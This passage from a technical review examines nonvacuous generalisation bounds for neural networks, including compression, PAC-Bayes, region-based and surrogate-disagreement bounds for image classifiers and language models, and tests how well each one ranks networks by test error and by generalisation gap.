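expected error of ĥ ≤ training error of ĥ + √[ (ℓ(ĥ) ln 2 + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ].

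The factor ln 2 converts bits into nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the code doesn't mark where each string ends, the string's length has to be encoded too, which adds only a few dozen nats.

This bound doesn't need random weights, but Zhou and colleagues added noise to the weights. A network that tolerates noise doesn't need its weights described exactly, so the noise reduces its effective size. For MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, the noise reduced the effective size from 452 to 350 KB (1 KB = 1,024 bytes).

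The resulting ImageNet bound was 96.5%, the first nonvacuous bound for a realistic architecture on that dataset. The compressed network got about 35% of the training images and 40% of the validation images wrong. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound rules out very little. It also depends on a form of PAC-Bayes sharper than the square-root formula. The network's compressed size of 350 KB comes to about 1.55 nats per training image, and with a 35% training error the square-root formula would give a bound above 100%. On MNIST with all ten digits, the compressed network took up 6.23 KB and the bound was 46%.

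Zhou and colleagues also prove that networks which overfit can't be compressed very far on average. If a network makes far fewer mistakes on training images than on new ones, its mistakes give information about which images were in the training set. The network must therefore use bits to store some of that information. Their experiment with a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 partly agrees with this. Removing half the weights hardly affected the training accuracy, even with completely random labels. When they removed more, the accuracy fell faster for networks trained with a larger share of random labels.

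### Training for the bound

Dziugaite and Roy optimised the bound after ordinary training. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues trained randomised networks on PAC-Bayes objectives. They also improved the prior by training an ordinary network on part of the training data and centring the prior on its weights, which is called a data-dependent prior. The bound is still valid because they computed it on the remaining images, which had no influence on the prior.

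For a small convolutional network on MNIST, a prior centred on random weights gave a bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. Using half the data to learn the prior reduced the bound to 1.55% and the test error to 1.04%. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight bounds on six datasets and also finds that learning the prior is crucial.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared four training objectives on CIFAR-10. Three come from PAC-Bayes bounds, and the fourth gives the divergence from the prior a tenth of its weight. The table covers their 15-layer networks that used 70% of the data for the prior.

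| Objective | Bound | Test error | Training error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic PAC-Bayes | 16.7% | 14.8% | 15.5% | −0.7 |
| Quadratic | 18.1% | 14.6% | 15.1% | −0.5 |
| Lambda | 21.2% | 14.4% | 14.8% | −0.4 |
| Reduced penalty | 55.7% | 14.1% | 9.5% | 4.7 |

The bound ranks these four networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps and in the reverse order of their test errors. An objective that lets the weights move further from the prior reduces both errors but increases the gap and the divergence. Three of the gaps are slightly negative, probably because the images kept for the bound were not used to choose the prior, so the error on them was close to the error on new images.

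Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report such a set of four for each combination of three depths and two ways of splitting the data. Counting from their figures:

| What differs within a pair | Pairs | In line with test error | In line with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 36 | 0 | 34 |
| Depth only | 24 | 24 | 22 |

This is the best ranking by gap in the work on nonvacuous bounds for surrogates, but it covers only 24 networks, all trained so that a bound could apply to them. Half of the 36 pairs include the reduced-penalty objective, whose gap is so much larger that those pairs are easy to rank. Many of the other gaps differ by less than the sampling error.

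In another experiment, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 networks on a tenth of the MNIST training set, varying six settings. The bound rose with the test error of the randomised networks, and less clearly with that of the networks without noise. On this basis, they recommend using the bound to choose settings, but they don't give a rank correlation or compare the bound with the generalisation gap. The CIFAR-10 results suggest caution, because if we had used the bound to choose among the four objectives, we would have picked the one with the highest test error every time.

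### A network in a random subspace

Zhou and colleagues trained a full network and then removed weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network easy to describe from the start by training only a few numbers. They write its weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the list of random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a list of d trainable numbers. A short random seed generates θ₀ and P, so describing the network only requires describing w. To shorten the description further, each entry of w can take only one of L values, which are also learned in training. A code that gives shorter strings to more common values then needs at most about

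d · H + L · (16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits,

with log₂ d rounded up. H is the average number of bits per entry and is at most log₂ L.

The best CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch has d = 3,500 and L = 7. Each entry therefore takes at most 2.81 bits, and the whole description is at most about 10,000 bits. Lotfi and colleagues report a size of 1.2 KB, which is about 9,800 bits or 6,800 nats. With 50,000 training images, the complexity term is

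√(6,800 / 100,000) ≈ 0.26.

The bound is 58.2%, which leaves about 32 points for the training error. Lotfi and colleagues use a sharper form of PAC-Bayes, but the kl formula also gives a training error of about 32%. They don't list the compressed networks' test errors.

A bound of 58.2% was a large improvement for a prior that uses no training data. When Lotfi and colleagues ran Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 without a data-dependent prior, the bound was 89.9%. On MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues' own bound was 11.6%, lower than Zhou and colleagues' 46%, because they needed only about 0.4 KB to describe the network.

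### What these bounds order correctly

Lotfi and colleagues mostly used their bounds to compare training conditions. In one comparison, θ₀ came from a network already trained on another dataset. This is called transfer learning, and it often lowers test error in practice.

| Dataset (source of the starting weights) | Bound from scratch | Size | Bound with transfer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (SVHN) | 11.6% | 0.4 KB | 9.0% | 0.4 KB |
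| Fashion-MNIST (CIFAR-10) | 32.8% | 0.8 KB | 28.2% | 0.9 KB |
| SVHN (ImageNet) | 36.1% | 1.3 KB | 29.1% | 1.4 KB |
| CIFAR-10 (ImageNet) | 58.2% | 1.2 KB | 35.1% | 1.0 KB |
| CIFAR-100 (ImageNet) | 94.6% | 4.1 KB | 81.3% | 2.8 KB |

The bound falls in all five cases, but the description gets clearly shorter only in the last two. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the network with transfer has a slightly longer description, so the complexity term alone would rank it worse. Even on CIFAR-10, shortening the description from 1.2 to 1.0 KB lowers the complexity term only from 0.26 to about 0.24, so most of the 23-point fall in the bound must come from a lower training error.

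The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer either, because the architecture also changes. The network trained from scratch is a small convolutional network, while the one with transfer is an EfficientNet-B0, which is larger and more modern. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST comparisons keep the same architecture and show much smaller improvements.

Other comparisons use deliberately corrupted data. Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with about 500,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network had the lower bound on normal images. After they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions rely on, it needed a much longer description to fit the data equally well, and its bound became the higher of the two. With shuffled labels, the bounds were 100% for every choice of d, because short descriptions couldn't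 fit the labels and those long enough to fit them were longer than the labels themselves.

They also tested networks with rotational symmetry built into their design. When the digits were rotated, these networks had lower bounds than ordinary networks with the same number of weights, but they had no advantage on upright digits. This result is rather impressive because counting weights couldn't distinguish the two kinds of network.

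The bounds handle network size less well. When Lotfi and colleagues widened their convolutional network, the best bound came from a version with only slightly more weights than there were training images. Networks wider than that needed longer descriptions and got worse bounds. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks tend to generalise better, so the bounds get a well-known trend wrong, at least with this compression method.

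These comparisons all cover a few training conditions, some of them extreme. None of the four main papers on these surrogate bounds, from Dziugaite and Roy to Lotfi and colleagues, reports how well its bound ranks a large collection of networks by generalisation gap. A bound that distinguishes networks trained on real labels from those trained on random labels might still do no better than chance at predicting which of two learning rates gives the smaller gap.

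### How much of the bound is training error

Zhang and Louis recomputed the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues on training sets of different sizes. Their first objection is that the compressed network's own training error makes up much of the bound. Ordinary networks can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but the compressed ones can't. Their training error rose with the number of training images until it was close to their test error. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound arguably measures how good the compression is, rather than explaining why the original network generalises.

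The published figures support this. The compressed CIFAR-10 network gets roughly a third of its training images wrong. On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues report a size of 46.3 KB and a bound of about 94% without a data-dependent prior. By the kl formula, these figures imply a training error of nearly 75%. The compressed network is therefore a poor stand-in for any of the 30 released ImageNet classifiers discussed earlier, none of which has a training error above 20%.

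The second objection is that the divergence barely changes as the training set grows, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis take this to mean that the divergence doesn't reflect how much there is to learn from the data.

I think the second objection is weaker than the first. Zhang and Louis kept d fixed, at 3,500 in one CIFAR-10 experiment and 10,000 in another. With d and L fixed, the length of the description can hardly change, whatever the data. Lotfi and colleagues chose d separately for each dataset, and their best values increase with difficulty, from 1,000 for MNIST to 2,500 for Fashion-MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. They would probably also choose a larger d for a larger training set, though confirming this would take an experiment. Even a constant divergence contributes less to the bound as the training set grows, because the formula divides it by the number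 of examples.

The first objection also has a partial reply. A high training error doesn't by itself make a bound low, so the compressed network still has to predict many labels from a short description. Listing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels takes 20.3 KB. In the best case, Lotfi and colleagues could describe a network and the corrections needed to recover every label in 8.6 KB. Random labels almost never allow such a saving, so the compressed networks have found real structure in the data despite their mistakes.

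But this reply supports using the bounds as evidence about datasets and architectures, and it doesn't help much with ranking trained networks. A compressed network that makes many training errors can have a gap close to zero, while the original network, which fits its training images perfectly, has a gap of 10 points or more. Lotfi and colleagues leave open how to relate a compressed network to the original, and other researchers have since computed bounds for the original networks directly.

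### When part of the data chooses the prior

Data-dependent priors lower the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues much further, to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, where the bound without such a prior is 93.5%. Lotfi and colleagues argue that even this large drop is not a breakthrough in explaining generalisation.

They split the training set into two parts, trained a network on the first, and used its weights as θ₀. The second part served to train w and compute the bound. On all six datasets, the best bound came from d = 0, which means that they did no further training at all. The bound then reduces to

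expected error ≤ error on the second part + √[ (ln(Dm/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) ],

where D is the number of weights and m is now the number of images in the second part. For ImageNet, each part has about 640,000 images. With five million weights and δ = 0.05, the square root is only about half a percentage point, so the remaining 40 points or so are simply the network's error on images it never trained on.

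This is essentially a test error with a margin for sampling. The network may have memorised much of the first part of the data, but that would not raise the bound. The same is largely true of the tightest bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. For their 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with the lowest bound, the network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 14.9%, and training the randomised network lowered it only to 14.8%. This further training helped more with nine layers and half the data in the prior, where the lambda objective cut the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%.

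Such bounds are valid and can be useful to someone who needs a guarantee. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also point out that the second part of the data still helps to train the final network. But these bounds wouldn't count as complexity measures in the 2019 experiment, because they rely on held-out data.

Without further training, the bound also ranks networks as a validation set would. This ranks them well by test error, but results for the 30 released ImageNet classifiers show that it ranks them poorly by generalisation gap.

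## Bounds computed on thirty unmodified ImageNet networks

A compression bound applies to the compressed copy of a network, but people use the original. In a 2025 paper, revised in 2026, Than and Phan bounded the error of the 30 PyTorch classifiers discussed earlier without compressing, retraining or adding noise to them. All 30 bounds lie between 40% and 56%, far below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Because the generalisation gaps of these networks are known, we can compare these nonvacuous bounds directly with them.

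### Counting images by region

The method divides the space of possible images into K regions. In the simplest version, Than and Phan pick 200 random points in that space and assign each training image to the region of its nearest point. They then count the number mᵢ of training images in each region i.

A network can do worse on new images than on training images for two reasons. The new images may fall into the regions in different proportions, or the network may make more mistakes on them within a region. The bound adds an allowance for both. With Than and Phan's settings, and without one negligible term, it is

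expected error ≤ training error + √(3.22 · u) + (√2 + 1) · √(T·L/m) + 2·T·L/m,

u = 1.07 · [ ½ Σᵢ (mᵢ/m)² + √((2/m) · ln(2K/δ)) ].

Here m is the number of training images, T is the number of regions that contain at least one of them, δ is 0.01 and L is ln(4K/δ). The constants 3.22 and 1.07 follow from the chosen 95% confidence level.

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images. If each of the 200 regions held the same number, the sum of squares would be 1/200. The first root would then add 15.0 percentage points and the last two terms 10.5, for a total allowance of 25.5. Random points divide the images much less evenly, which raises the sum of squares and brings the actual allowance to 36.65 points. Changing the number of regions wouldn't help much, because more regions lower the first root but raise the other terms. The total would be 24.6 points for 100 equal regions and 26.6 for 50.

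Than and Phan also try two better partitions. Placing the random points among the internal features of a pretrained ResNet-18 reduces the allowance to 31.97 points, and clustering the ImageNet validation images reduces it to 26.49. The theorem requires the regions to be chosen independently of the training set. The ResNet-18 partition probably breaks this rule if that network learned its features from the same ImageNet training images.

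Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, raise a similar objection to the first version of the method, which clustered the training images themselves. When they recomputed the bound on smaller datasets, choosing the regions from separate images, it was 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, compared with a 90% error rate for random guessing. With randomly placed regions, the bound was vacuous on both datasets. The method therefore needs a very large training set, and even then its allowance is larger than the gap of any of the 30 networks.

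### The same allowance for every network

The allowance depends on how the training images are spread over the regions, but not on the network. Subtracting the training error from the bound therefore leaves 36.65 points for all 30. The table shows five of them, with the bound for randomly placed regions:

| Network | Training error | Bound | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 40.1% | 20.3% | 16.9 |
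| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8% | 40.5% | 15.6% | 11.7 |
| RegNet Y 128GF e2e | 5.6% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 6.2 |
| ViT B 16 linear | 15.0% | 51.6% | 18.1% | 3.1 |
| VGG13 BN | 19.2% | 55.9% | 28.4% | 9.2 |

When used to bound the generalisation gap, the method gives ViT B 16 linear and ViT L 16 V1 the same value, although one network's gap is five times the other's. It can't rank any of the 435 pairs of networks by gap.

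The full bound on test error ranks the networks in exactly the same order as their training errors. ViT L 16 V1 gets the lowest bound because it fits its training images best, but it has the largest gap of the 30. A count from Than and Phan's figures shows that the bound puts 117 pairs of networks in the wrong order by test error (27%, with a τ of 0.46) and 276 pairs in the wrong order by gap (63%, with a τ of −0.27).

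The bound therefore ranks the networks better than chance by test error but worse than chance by gap. A network that makes fewer mistakes on its training images usually makes fewer on new images too, but the improvement on new images is often smaller, which widens the gap. A bound that adds a constant to the training error gives such a network a lower value, which matches its lower test error but not its larger gap.

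Than and Phan report that their bound and the training error each have a correlation of 0.79 with the test error. The correlations must be equal because the bound adds the same constant to every network's training error. The bound therefore ranks the networks in the same order as the training error does.

### Errors in the published figures

One of the 30 test errors is wrong. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists an accuracy of 83.368% for RegNet Y 32GF V2, but Than and Phan give 81.982%, which is the accuracy of the much smaller RegNet Y 3.2GF. The correction lowers the larger network's test error from 18.0% to 16.6% and, assuming the reported training error belongs to that network, its gap from 14.3 to 12.9 points. The corrected gap is still four times that of ViT B 16 linear. With this correction, the bound orders 115 pairs of networks opposite to their test errors and 274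 opposite to their gaps, so the conclusions stay the same.

The bounds for the two better partitions also contain a mistake. They should be 31.97 and 26.49 points above each network's training error, and for the first 20 networks they are. In nine of the last ten rows, each bound is instead exactly that far above the training error of another network in the group. Putting the ten names in alphabetical order restores every match, so the bounds were evidently listed in a different order from the networks. Once this is corrected, all three partitions rank the networks identically.

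### Other training data and other image sizes

Seven of the 30 networks learned from Instagram images before they were trained on ImageNet. This earlier training used a method called SWAG and about 3.6 billion images with their hashtags, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for regnety_320.swag_ft_in1k*. The "linear" networks keep their SWAG layers frozen during ImageNet training. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.regnet*, ImageNet training adjusts all the layers in the "e2e" (end-to-end) networks.

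These seven networks have the seven smallest gaps in the pool, from 3.1 to 6.2 points. A bound that counts only ImageNet images has no way to reflect the extra data. Leaving them out gives the following counts, with the RegNet error corrected in both rows:

| Pool | Pairs | Test-error order reversed | Gap order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 networks | 435 | 115 (26%) | 274 (63%) |
| 23 networks trained only on ImageNet | 253 | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |

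Among the remaining 23 networks, training error is a much better guide to test error. The bound also ranks these networks better by test error, but slightly worse by generalisation gap. The extra training data therefore explains nearly half of the bound's disagreement rate with the test error ranking, but none of its disagreement with the gap ranking.

Image size could distort some of the measured gaps. Than and Phan describe a single procedure for preparing images, which ends with a 224 by 224 pixel crop. PyTorch tests the end-to-end version of RegNet Y 32GF at 384 by 384, and its listed operation counts imply the same size for the 128GF version. If Than and Phan measured the training errors of these two networks on the smaller crops, they probably overestimated the errors and so underestimated the gaps. PyTorch also resizes images slightly differently before cropping them for the newer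 V2 releases of the RegNets. According to PyTorch, the correct preparation can vary even between two sets of weights for the same network, and the wrong one can reduce accuracy.

The 23-network pool excludes both end-to-end networks, so the mismatch in image size can't explain the result there. Smaller differences in preparation could still change the order of networks with nearly equal gaps. Settling their order would require measuring both errors with each network's own preparation.

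### A network that memorises its training set

Than and Phan present the bound as a guarantee for any trained network, assuming only that the examples are independent and the loss has a fixed maximum. Those assumptions aren't enough for the bound to hold for every trained network.

Suppose someone replaces all the ImageNet labels with random ones and trains a network until it has memorised them. The images don't change, so the counts in the 200 regions and the allowance stay the same. With a training error of zero, the upper bound on the expected error is 36.65%. But no network can predict random labels better than chance, so with 1,000 classes the true error on new images is 99.9%. The bound fails every time, when it should fail at most 5% of the time.

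The argument would also work with a lookup table of the training images, so it doesn't depend on how easily a particular network memorises ImageNet.

The proof goes wrong when it compares the errors on training images with the errors on new images from the same region. It treats the network as fixed and the training images in each region as fresh random draws. This would be valid for a network chosen before the images were collected, but a trained network has adapted to those images, so its errors on them are no longer a fair sample of its errors in the region. For a network chosen in advance, the proof would be unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality would give an allowance of about 0.1 points at the same confidence level.

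All 30 published bounds are true of their networks, since each lies well above the measured test error. But they hold because these networks have gaps below 36.65 points, a fact learned from the test set. The 30 networks are therefore not an example of valid, nonvacuous guarantees for unmodified networks, whichever partition is used. This does not affect the ranking results, which depend only on the numerical values.

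### Where the 0.99 correlation comes from

Than and Phan have a second bound that does depend on the network. It keeps the error aᵢ that the network makes on new images in each region, instead of replacing it with the worst case. One of its main ingredients is

Align = Σᵢ aᵢ · √(mᵢ/m).

Across six of the networks, the correlation with test error is 0.986 for Align and 0.989 for the whole bound. Than and Phan conclude that Align can be an accurate indicator for comparing two models.

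Nobody can calculate the aᵢ from training images, because they are errors on new data. Than and Phan estimate them on the ImageNet validation set, which is also the source of the test errors that PyTorch publishes. The test error is itself a weighted sum of the same regional errors:

test error = Σᵢ aᵢ · (share of validation images in region i).

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the regions. If the 200 regions held equal shares, Align would be exactly √200, or about 14, times the test error, and the correlation would be 1. In the published figures, Align is between 10 and 12 times the test error for all six networks. (This uses PyTorch's test error for the first version of Swin B, where Than and Phan's list gives that of the second.)

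Their own comparison confirms the explanation. When they estimate the network-dependent part of the bound from validation images, its correlation with test error is 0.992, but this falls to 0.793 when they use training images, almost the same as for the training error alone. The improvement comes from using the answers on the validation set, which a complexity measure isn't allowed to do.

### Bounds based on robustness

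Than and Phan compare their method with two earlier bounds, one published by Kawaguchi and colleagues in 2022 and the other by Than, Phan and Vu in 2025. Both also divide the inputs into regions, but they depend on how the network behaves within each region. They are called robustness-based because they are lower for a network whose loss varies little between nearby examples. Than and Phan use the validation set to approximate the parts of these bounds they can't compute.

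For 17 of the released networks, the 2022 bound is between 132% and 150%, so it is vacuous. The 2025 bound is between 42% and 60%, about the same as the new bound.

The 2025 bound is a useful comparison because, unlike the new one, its allowance differs between networks. Than and Phan give training errors for 15 of the 17 networks, which form 105 pairs. Counting from their figures:

| Bound | Test-error order reversed | Gap order reversed |
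|---|---|---|
| Robustness-based (2025) | 3 of 105 | 51 of 105 |
| Training error plus a constant | 7 of 105 | 55 of 105 |

The robustness-based bound ranks the networks almost perfectly by test error, partly because its approximation uses validation images, but it ranks them no better than chance by generalisation gap. How good the bound looks therefore depends on which of the two a study reports. This pool is also easier to rank than the full 30, because it contains only VGGs, ResNets, DenseNets and Swin Transformers, none of which had the extra Instagram training.

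### Adding disagreement to a surrogate's bound

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an unmodified network by taking a surrogate network that has a good bound of its own and measuring how often the two networks give different answers. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura had already shown how to convert compression bounds into bounds for the original network, but Bazinet and colleagues point out that the earlier result contains constants that nobody can compute.

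The procedure for a classifier has four steps:

1. Train the original network in any way.
2. Train a surrogate of a kind that existing theory can handle, and compute a bound on its error.
3. Run both networks on images that neither used in training, and count the images they label differently. This step needs no correct labels.
4. Calculate an upper limit on how often they would differ on new images, and add it to the surrogate's bound.

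The last step works because the original can only be wrong where the surrogate is right if the two give different labels. Hence

expected error of original ≤ expected error of surrogate + probability that they differ.

Suppose the original network and its surrogate predict different labels for 1,260 of 9,000 unlabelled images, or 14%. Allowing for chance, the true rate of disagreement is very probably below 15%. If the bound on the surrogate's error is 20%, the original's error is at most 20% + 15% = 35%.

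These are close to the real figures for CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. They report the following averages over five runs, for bounds that hold with 99% probability:

| Dataset and surrogate | Surrogate's test error | Surrogate's bound | Bound on original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, compressed | 0.89% | 2.45% | 3.45% |
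| MNIST, randomised (PAC-Bayes) | 0.82% | 2.28% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed | 14.95% | 20.15% | 35.06% |
| CIFAR-10, randomised (PAC-Bayes) | 11.33% | 14.04% | 28.13% |

For the same original networks, a norm-based bound came to more than 10⁸% on MNIST and 10²¹% on CIFAR-10. Unlike the region-based bound, the surrogate-based bound also passes the random-label test. A network that had memorised random labels would either disagree with the surrogate on most new images or share the surrogate's large error, and the bound would be high in both cases.

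Bazinet and colleagues' best surrogate was also the simplest, a second network trained on a random part of the training set and tested on the rest. It gave a bound for the original network of 1.78% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10. The second network's complexity doesn't enter the bound, because the remaining images serve as an ordinary labelled test set.

The bound for the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate, like those with data-dependent priors, is close to a test on held-out images. The surrogate began as a ResNet-18 trained on half the training set, and the bound used only the other half. What it learned afterwards takes only 0.03 KB to describe, and Bazinet and colleagues note that this later training improved it only marginally, if at all.

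The practical advantage is that the second set of images needs no labels. With labels for those 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary test would bound the original network's error at about 6.4%, far below any value in the table.

### Could disagreement rank networks?

Bazinet and colleagues didn't test this. They bound one original architecture per image dataset, so their results contain no order to check.

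The obvious way to rank many networks would be to compare them all with one surrogate. The surrogate's bound would then be the same for everyone, and only the disagreement would matter. But a network can differ from the surrogate because it is better. Take a surrogate with an error of 15% and a bound of 20%, and ignore the small allowance for chance:

| Network | Error | Differs from surrogate | Bound |
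|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects ten of the surrogate's 15 points of error | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Exact copy of the surrogate | 15% | 0% | 20% |

The network with a third of the errors gets the higher bound. In this set-up, networks more similar to the surrogate get lower bounds, which puts the best networks at a disadvantage when the surrogate is mediocre. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 approaches this situation. Its test error is nine points below the compressed surrogate's, so the two must differ on at least about 9% of test images.

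Giving each network its own surrogate would avoid this problem, but the ranking would then depend on how good a surrogate the researchers found for each network. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that finding one for a very complex model can be hard. They also try training the surrogate to imitate the original on the unlabelled examples, which should bring the two closer together. However, they did this only for two text classifiers, and it wouldn't make the remaining slack equal across networks.

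The method bounds test error, so ranking networks by gap would require subtracting each original network's training error from its bound. The result is a bound on the network's generalisation gap. Released networks differ widely in training error, so this subtraction could change the order completely.

The disagreement between two networks also limits how far apart their test errors can be, even if neither has a useful bound. Bazinet and colleagues use this to check low-precision copies of the text classifiers. For some copies that store each weight in 4 bits, they could guarantee a difference in error of at most about 2 points. The guarantee doesn't show which network is better. Finding that out requires labels only for the images on which the networks differ, because two networks that give an image the same label are either both right or both wrong. If two released networks differ on 1,260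 of 9,000 images, labelling those 1,260 is enough to estimate the difference in test error. Subtracting the difference in training error then gives the difference in gap.

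## Bounds for language models and for adapting pretrained models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits, and a probability of one in a billion gives about 30 bits. The bounds for image classifiers require a loss with a maximum and independent examples, but this loss has no maximum, and the tokens of a document depend on one another. Only whole documents are independent, and a training set has far fewer documents than tokens.

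Large language models are also hard to rank by generalisation gap, because their gaps are usually so close to zero that noise can easily determine the order. These models usually see each text about once, so their training loss is computed on text that is new to them and is already close to the loss on unseen text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap in this setting as extremely small compared with the rest of the loss, but cites this as a known observation and doesn't measure it. The translation models of Yang and colleagues had larger gaps to rank because they went over their training data repeatedly.

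### Bounds on whole documents

The first nonvacuous bounds for language-model pretraining came from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They give the loss a maximum by mixing the model's prediction p with a uniform guess over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

smoothed p = (1 − α) · p + α/V.

GPT-2, the model they worked with, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Smoothing with α = 0.1 gives every token a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss on any token can't exceed about 19 bits, but it can also add up to 0.15 bits to that loss.

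The compression bound then works much as it does for image classifiers:

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ].

Here m is the number of documents, Δ is the range of the smoothed loss, and ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the compressed size of the model h in nats.

Computing the training loss on 9 billion tokens would take three days on eight graphics processors. Lotfi and colleagues therefore estimate it from 10,000 random documents, which takes 45 minutes on one processor. They then add an allowance for sampling error, which is about 0.23 bits for α = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

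SubLoRA makes the model small enough by combining two kinds of compression. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), writes the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, this takes 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The second, the random-subspace method from the image-classifier bounds, generates those numbers from an even shorter trainable list.

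The table shows the results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, in bits per token. Random guessing scores 15.62.

| Training method | Bound | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The bound ranks the three compressed models correctly by validation loss, but it ranks the ordinary model last, although that model is by far the best. It therefore reverses three of the six pairs, as many as a random ranking would on average. The SubLoRA model is also a poor substitute for the original, since much of the text it generates is ungrammatical.

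Lotfi and colleagues also trained larger versions with SubLoRA on the same data and concluded that larger models have better bounds. The evidence for this is weak:

| Weights | Bound on loss (bits) | Bound on top-1 error | Bound on top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.41% | 58.34% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 95.99% | 58.40% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.69% | 58.49% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.17% | 59.25% |
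| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.51% | 58.89% |

A top-100 error occurs when the correct token isn't among the model's 100 most likely guesses. The smallest model has the highest bound on loss but the lowest bound on top-100 error. The loss bound doesn't fall steadily as model size increases. Across a wider set of models, the error bounds were consistently lower for smaller models. The larger models might have done better with more tuning, because the researchers were able to search the settings thoroughly only for the 124-million-parameter version.

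### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number of documents in the bound with the much larger number of tokens. The tokens don't need to be independent. The proof takes the difference between each token's loss and the expected value of that loss given all the preceding text. Given that text, each difference has an expected value of zero, so the sum of the differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far the sum can move from zero. The formula has the same form as before, except that m is now the number of tokens.

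A larger m allows larger models. Lotfi and colleagues could take a released model and only quantise it, which means storing each weight in a few bits, instead of training one in a special compressed form. The quantised GPT-2 small has a bound of 7.61 bits and generates coherent text. Their best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from a table of short word sequences, was 10.5 bits.

The price is a weaker guarantee. The new bound limits

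average over training contexts of the expected loss on a freshly drawn next token,

where the context is all the text before that token. It doesn't cover new contexts. Suppose a training document contains "The capital of France is Paris". Redrawing the last word almost always gives "Paris" again, so a model that has memorised the sentence does well on this test without having learned anything it could use elsewhere. After "Yesterday I bought a", the next word could be almost anything, and memorising the original one helps much less. Lotfi and colleagues estimate that next tokens are often hard to predict even from long contexts, so a low bound does require some generalisation. But a model's gap on entirely new text could still be larger than the bound allows.

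Within each model family tested, the bound gets worse as the models get larger. Meta's LLaMA models below use 2 bits per weight.

| Family | Number of weights | Bounds in the same order (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124, 355 and 774 million | 7.61, 8.50, 10.47 |
| LLaMA 1 | 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion | 4.29, 4.60, 5.37, 6.10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 4.28, 4.52, 6.14 |
| Antibody models | 94, 212 and 377 million | 1.62, 2.06, 2.41 |

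(The paper's main table gives 6.39 for the largest LLaMA 2, but that row matches the chat version in the full results.)

Larger GPT-2 models do better on every benchmark the paper lists for these three sizes, so the bound ranks each of the three pairs in the opposite order to their performance. The larger LLaMA models generally have a lower loss too. The paper reports validation losses of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.28 for the antibody models, which predict amino acid sequences, and the largest model has the lowest loss but the highest bound.

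This is due to the complexity term. LLaMA 2's bounds use a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. With 2 bits per weight and a Δ of about 18 bits, the term is roughly 1.1 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 bits for the 70-billion-parameter one, so the larger model would need a loss 2.5 bits lower to match the smaller one's bound. The term hardly differs between models of equal size and precision, so the bound ranks them by their loss on the sample. The chat version of each LLaMA 2 model therefore has a higher bound than the original, because it predicts ordinary text less well.

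None of these figures ranks models by pretraining gap. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what the LLaMA models were trained on, so their loss on the 1.2 trillion tokens may not be a training loss. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bound still holds because any other training text can be treated as part of a data-dependent prior.

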